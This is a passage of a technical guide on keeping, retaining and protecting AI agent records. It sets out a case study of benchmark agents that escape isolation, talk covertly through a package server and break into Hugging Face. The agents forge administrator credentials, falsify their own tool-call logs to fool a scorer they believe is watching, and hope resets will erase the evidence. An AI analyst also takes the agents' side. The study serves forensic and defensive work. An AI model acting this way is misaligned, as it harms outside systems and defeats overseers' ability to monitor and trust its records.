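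Deleting one entry rarely removes everything about a person. An agent may repeat a customer's name in its reasoning, in a compaction summary and in its notes, and a search for the name will miss a description such as "the dentist in Leeds with the late refund". If an agent handles one customer per run, encrypting each run with a single key works better than using a key per entry, because deleting that key makes all the run's entries unreadable. However, this also destroys the run's other evidence.

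The recorder should keep passwords out of the log, just as it keeps out access tokens. If a password is logged anyway, the operator should change it at once, so that the logged copy is useless and the record doesn't have to be altered.

### Whether a leftover hash is personal data

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a person whom others could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A plain hash of an email address usually meets this test, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for a match. European data protection authorities have long classed hashing as *pseudonymisation*, which makes data harder to link to a person but doesn't make it anonymous.

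Whether a hash is personal data can depend on who holds it. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. An operator that still has the text or the random value should treat its hashes as personal data, though an auditor who received only the hashes might not have to.

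Once the text and every copy of the random value have been deleted, there is a good argument that the hash is no longer personal data, since nobody can connect it with anything. The header is more likely to be a problem, because a customer number, an exact time and the word "refund" may identify someone even without the hash. The operator should remove customer numbers from headers, or give each customer a random identifier and keep the list matching identifiers to customers where it can be erased. It should also get legal advice before putting hashes on a blockchain, because it couldn't delete them if a regulator decided they were personal data.

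### When the model provider keeps nothing

Some model providers offer *zero-retention agreements*, under which they don't store a customer's inputs or the model's outputs after returning the response. A hospital or bank may insist on one so that the provider has no stored copies to leak or hand over.

The agreement also removes a possible second record of the run. If someone deletes the operator's transcript, the provider has no copy. The provider's bill still shows how many calls the operator made, which can reveal that entries are missing but not what they contained. Without storing any text, the provider could sign a receipt for each call with the time and a hash of the input and output. The operator would keep the receipts and could later use them to show that it hadn't altered its transcript. The hash would need a random value here too.

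Bolin explains that, for zero-retention customers of Codex, OpenAI keeps the key to the encrypted blocks of reasoning but not the blocks themselves. The operator has the blocks but can't read them. It should save them anyway, because OpenAI might agree to decrypt them after a serious incident. If OpenAI has deleted the key by then, the reasoning can't be recovered.

A zero-retention agreement probably doesn't release an operator from the AI Act. A company that builds a recruitment agent on someone else's model will usually be the provider of the high-risk system, and it controls the logs that its own harness writes. It has to keep those logs for six months whatever the model's supplier does. The operator should also check what the agreement covers, because it may exclude content that the supplier flags as misuse, or features that need storage, such as hosted files, and it doesn't bind the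 other services that the agent calls.

### A retention schedule

These periods would suit an operator with no stricter legal duty. They are judgements, because nobody has measured how long people investigating incidents involving agents need each kind of record.

| Material | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Headers, hashes and deposit receipts | Several years, without customers' names or numbers |
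| Full text of model inputs, outputs, tool calls and results | Six months to a year |
| Versions of plan files | As long as the full text of the run |
| Versions of memory files and standing instructions | While the agent uses the file, and at least six months more |
| Passwords and access tokens | Never stored |
| Anything connected with a suspected incident | Until the investigation and any legal dispute have ended |

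The operator should test deletion as well as storage. It can add a made-up customer's data to a run, have the agent write about that customer in its notes, and force a compaction. It then deletes the customer's data and asks a colleague to look for traces in the transcript, the summaries, the saved file versions, the central log system and the backups. Finally, it runs the verifier, which should still accept the chain.

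## Reconstructing an incident from agent records

In August 2026, outside investigators examined the transcripts of about 1,300 agents to find out how many had attacked Hugging Face in July. They described the records' defects in detail, so the case is a good test of the measures in the previous sections.

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But some tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way around them found they could leave messages for each other on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how OpenAI would score their work, and agents broke into parts of its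 production systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

The companies made that link by comparing independent records. OpenAI says its staff, responding to an alert, had preserved files from an outside storage account the agents had used. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

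METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside inquiry. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't rerun the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so they had to rely on the records.

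### Who chose the records

OpenAI selected all the transcripts, and the selection changed a great deal between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Message-board entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Search for signs of the intrusion | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As before | 1.2 million |
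| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including 1,196 from a new search | Search for the message board's folder name | 1.2 million |

The first search looked for known signs of the attack, such as Hugging Face's web address and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. It could easily miss agents that had helped in ways nobody had thought to search for. The August search covered ExploitGym runs of the two models from 7 to 13 July and used a much simpler rule, which picked every transcript that contained the board's folder name followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. This gave 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

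The simple rule is better for an outside investigation because anyone can work out which agents it omits. These are the agents that never touched the board and those that mentioned it only in a lost part of the transcript.

OpenAI copied the board's folder on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million files and subfolders, and METR worked directly only with the 1.2 million entries whose names began with "zz". METR examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher, and they didn't look like deliberate messages.

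About 87 percent of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files, which agents shared by splitting them into hundreds or thousands of parts. METR put the pieces back together and arrived at roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. Counting every entry as a message would have overstated the number of messages almost twentyfold.

### Estimating how much was missing

The investigators measured how much their transcripts covered by picking random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If the transcripts were complete, this search would find every author.

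On the second visit, METR drew 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It traced only three of the 15 to an author in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25 percent of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30 percent. METR's first two drafts therefore rested on a minority of the relevant activity.

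METR repeated the test on the third visit with 100 new messages and the larger set of transcripts. An AI analyst found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages. METR attributes six more to agents in the dataset even though the actions that wrote them were missing, in most cases because the transcript had ended too early or lost a section. It found no author for the remaining message.

According to METR, the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, but the transcripts contain only a bit over 90 percent of it. A separate estimate, based on how long the lost sections lasted, suggested that 3 to 4 percent of these agents' activity had disappeared. METR's calculation first gave 7.5 percent, but METR considers that figure too high for reasons that OpenAI redacted.

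A sample of 100 supports these figures reasonably well. If agents outside the dataset had written 5 percent of the messages, the chance of finding at most one of theirs in the sample would be

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 0.04.

The true share is probably over 95 percent, although "well over" rests on the single best estimate. The 93 traced actions are consistent with anything from about 86 to 97 percent. An investigator would have to trace every one of about 300 random messages to show with similar confidence that less than 1 percent is missing.

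The test can only sample messages that were still on the board, so it can't detect deleted messages or agents that read the board without writing to it. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through other parts of Artifactory and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the board's folder held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. METR finds this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully.

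Recovering nearly all the messages doesn't guarantee finding nearly all the agents. If 1% of 63,000 messages are missing, those 630 could have come from one agent or from several hundred that wrote only once or twice. If the investigation depends on finding every participant, the operator also needs a complete list of runs to check against.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them from clues in the transcripts:

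1. They searched for tool results that happened to show the real time, such as the output of a command that prints the date.
2. They discarded any that conflicted with the run's start, its end or the order of its steps.
3. They spread the steps between two known times evenly.
4. For steps before the first known time or after the last, they continued the pace of nearby steps if at least four known times supported it. Otherwise they used the run's approximate start or end.

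For example, if a transcript shows 10:00 at one point and 10:10 twenty steps later, spacing the steps evenly puts the end of the fifth step at 10:02:30. But if the fourth step was a download that took eight minutes, and the other steps took equal time, the fifth would have ended at about 10:08:25.

METR tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding one known time and estimating it from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. This test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, and most of the hidden ones were close to other known times.

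METR therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The transcript had shown times for ten of them, and those times were accurate to within seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and METR's estimates for them were accurate to within a few minutes. But ten checks are too few to rule out occasional large errors. If 5 percent of such estimates were off by hours, ten random checks would miss all of them about 60 percent of the time.

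Estimates like these can show that work on one project surged on a particular morning. They can't show which of two agents acted first if their actions were seconds apart, which matters when an investigator wants to know which one copied the other's idea. In one case, METR's method dated an apparently falsified entry to before the message board existed. METR concluded that either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or nobody had falsified the entry.

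### What the defects prevented

| Defect | What the investigators couldn't do |
|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | Put nearly simultaneous actions by different agents in order |
| Gaps after container resets | Read what the agent did in the lost section |
| Runs cut off early | Tell how some runs ended, or whether the agent was still working |
| Board copied after agents had gained administrator rights | Rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages |
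| Falsified entries | Assume that every recorded command and result was real |

A reset returned the agent's container to an earlier state and removed recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent noticed messages on the board in its name that it couldn't remember sending. The messages survived because they were on a different system, and they allowed METR to detect the gap. Some agents hoped to use a reset to erase incriminating entries. METR saw no sign that any succeeded, but if one had, the reset would have removed much of the evidence of it.

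Transcripts that ended early left similar uncertainty. In the sample of 100 messages, one appeared on the board 30 minutes after its author's transcript ended, another two hours after, and a third about three and a half hours after. A background program had written the third, so either the agent was still working without a record, or the program kept running after the agent had stopped.

METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially altered the board before OpenAI copied it. It saw agents try to delete messages without success, and they had little reason to do so. But it notes that agents had administrator rights on a system running Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. The period of risk was probably longer, because OpenAI's timeline shows agents using forged administrator credentials on Artifactory on the morning of 13 July. METR's transcripts came from runs up to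 that date, so they reveal little about the following week.

The falsified entries are the most troubling defect. In at least 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the total, METR found tool calls where the recorded command or result didn't match what had happened. The true number is probably higher, because METR's search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI had never set up that check.

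OpenAI acknowledges that the models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR, however, writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it was given, and guesses that a scoring model would have read transcripts like these.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI meant only that nobody had changed existing entries. METR's evidence is stronger on whether false entries reached the stored transcripts, because METR counted the affected transcripts and describes specific cases. Anyone who receives a similar assurance should ask which log it refers to and whether it covers entries that were already false when the recorder stored them.

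METR still considers large undetected changes unlikely. All the falsified entries it found were small tests and easy to recognise, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. Moving from such tests to tampering that leaves no trace would be a big step. If agents had made it, METR would expect to find some cases in between, and it found none. It also saw no messages on the board announcing that such tampering had succeeded, although it didn't search for them thoroughly.

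This reasoning is sensible but weaker for the period after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR acknowledges that this could have given the agents new ways to edit stored transcripts.

### What standard integrity measures would have changed

OpenAI told METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR cites no signature or deposited hash that could have confirmed this. Standard integrity measures would have helped with most of the defects in the records, but not with the falsified entries, unless the recorder had also had a source of information that the agents couldn't influence.

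| Defect | Time stamps | Signatures | Hash chain with outside deposits | Recorder outside the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No times for actions | Cured | Not cured | Not cured | Cured if it records times |
| Gaps after resets | Visible as jumps in time | Not cured | Visible, but content still lost | Cured |
| Runs cut off early | Not cured | Not cured | Visible if the deposits continue | Cured if the recorder keeps running |
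| Possible changes to the board | Not cured | Edits visible, deletions not | Both visible | Cured by a protected second copy |
| Falsified entries | Occasional clues | Not cured | Not cured | Cured only where it can see what really happened |

Time stamps would have been the easiest improvement. A recorder that noted the time of each action, using a clock that the agents couldn't change, would have made the whole reconstruction unnecessary.

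Signatures would have ruled out later edits by the agents, as long as they couldn't get the signing key. OpenAI would presumably have held the key, so it could still have edited the records. Signatures also wouldn't have exposed the falsified entries, because the recorder would have signed them like any others.

After one agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board contained 429 signed messages, under 1 percent of the total. Signatures let other agents check that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that the messages were true. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

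A hash chain would have exposed later edits to the transcripts, but a reset could have rolled back the chain too. Detecting that loss would have required an outside party to store the number of records and the latest hash, as *Halo-record*, a Help Net Security article about an open-source logging tool, recommends. METR could then have seen roughly how many records each reset had removed, but not what they contained.

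The message board raises a different problem, because an operator can only chain records that it knows about. Agents built the board out of folder names on a server meant for software packages, and nobody at OpenAI had set it up as a record. The operator can, however, protect the server's own log of requests in advance. OpenAI's timeline gives the times and result codes of some requests to Artifactory, so OpenAI evidently had such a log for at least part of the period. Comparing that log with the copied folder could reveal messages that had since disappeared, unless someone had also altered the log.

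Recording outside the agents' reach already worked in part. Agents found log files inside their containers and often edited them, but the edits did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate mechanism produced them. METR found no case in which an agent had succeeded in changing an earlier entry. An outside recorder that only added entries would also have kept the sections lost in resets, with a note marking each reset.

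Such a recorder would still have stored false results from a machine that an agent had taken over, so investigators would need a second, independent record to identify the falsified entries. Hugging Face's logs could provide one for the attack itself. If a transcript showed a harmless command while Hugging Face recorded an intrusion from the same agent, the investigator would know which entry to distrust. METR made one broad comparison of this kind and found that its transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access.

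None of these four measures would have let METR confirm that OpenAI had handed over every relevant run. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR saw the transcripts that two searches had picked out. If OpenAI had deposited a list of all its runs beforehand, with a final hash for each, METR could have chosen runs at random and checked that the transcripts it received were the originals.

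### Reading more than people can read

Even perfect transcripts would have been far too long for three people to read. Many contained several million tokens. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one transcript and more than thirty working years to read them all.

METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. For each kind of behaviour they were looking for, the model went through every transcript, listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. A second AI analyst then studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the AI analysts produced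 well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not read all of them.

The analysts made serious errors. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, which METR learned of only through follow-up work on the third visit. When METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, only three to six of the ten examples the model returned were real.

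Some errors consistently favoured the agents under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case. The second analyst suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

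Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also created a conflict of interest, because the model had powered about 5 percent of the agents involved. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. An operator can reduce this risk by having a model from another developer repeat the most important searches. People can then concentrate on the passages where the two models' results differ.

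Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. That may be optimistic for subtler misconduct. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that human auditors with full research traces scored an AUROC of 0.59 at spotting deliberate sabotage, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

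Hugging Face faced a smaller version of the same problem. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI analysts went through more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, and that they did in hours what would usually take days. A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. It covered about 17,600 actions grouped into 6,280 clusters, with 7,677 of the actions on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. At one action a minute, a person would need twelve days without a break to read them all.

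The reconstruction also had gaps. Brian Kuan, who develops the logging tool in the Help Net Security article, points out that Hugging Face said it could retrieve only some of the agents' logs. The total of 17,600 therefore counts only the actions Hugging Face could reconstruct, and the agents may have taken more.

Safety filters on AI models also hindered both teams. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, whose filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, so the stolen credentials also stayed in-house. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave it access without them. An operator should arrange a suitable model before an incident and test it on an old attack log.

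Some of the most useful findings required very little reading. OpenAI counted how often its models had solved each ExploitGym task and found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) in many attempts. These tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, and OpenAI has it only because it kept the results of failed attempts.

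Records also help less if nobody acts on them in time. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced a security alert to agents that were using an earlier message board on Artifactory, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

An investigator who has to rely on AI analysts can estimate how much they miss by planting known examples of misconduct in copies of the transcripts before the search. If the analysts find 40 of 50 planted falsifications, they are catching about 80 percent, and a count of 96 real ones would suggest a total of around 120. The planted examples need to be as hard to spot as the real ones, or the estimated total will be too low. People should also read a random sample of the passages that the analysts didn't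 flag, since those may contain kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.
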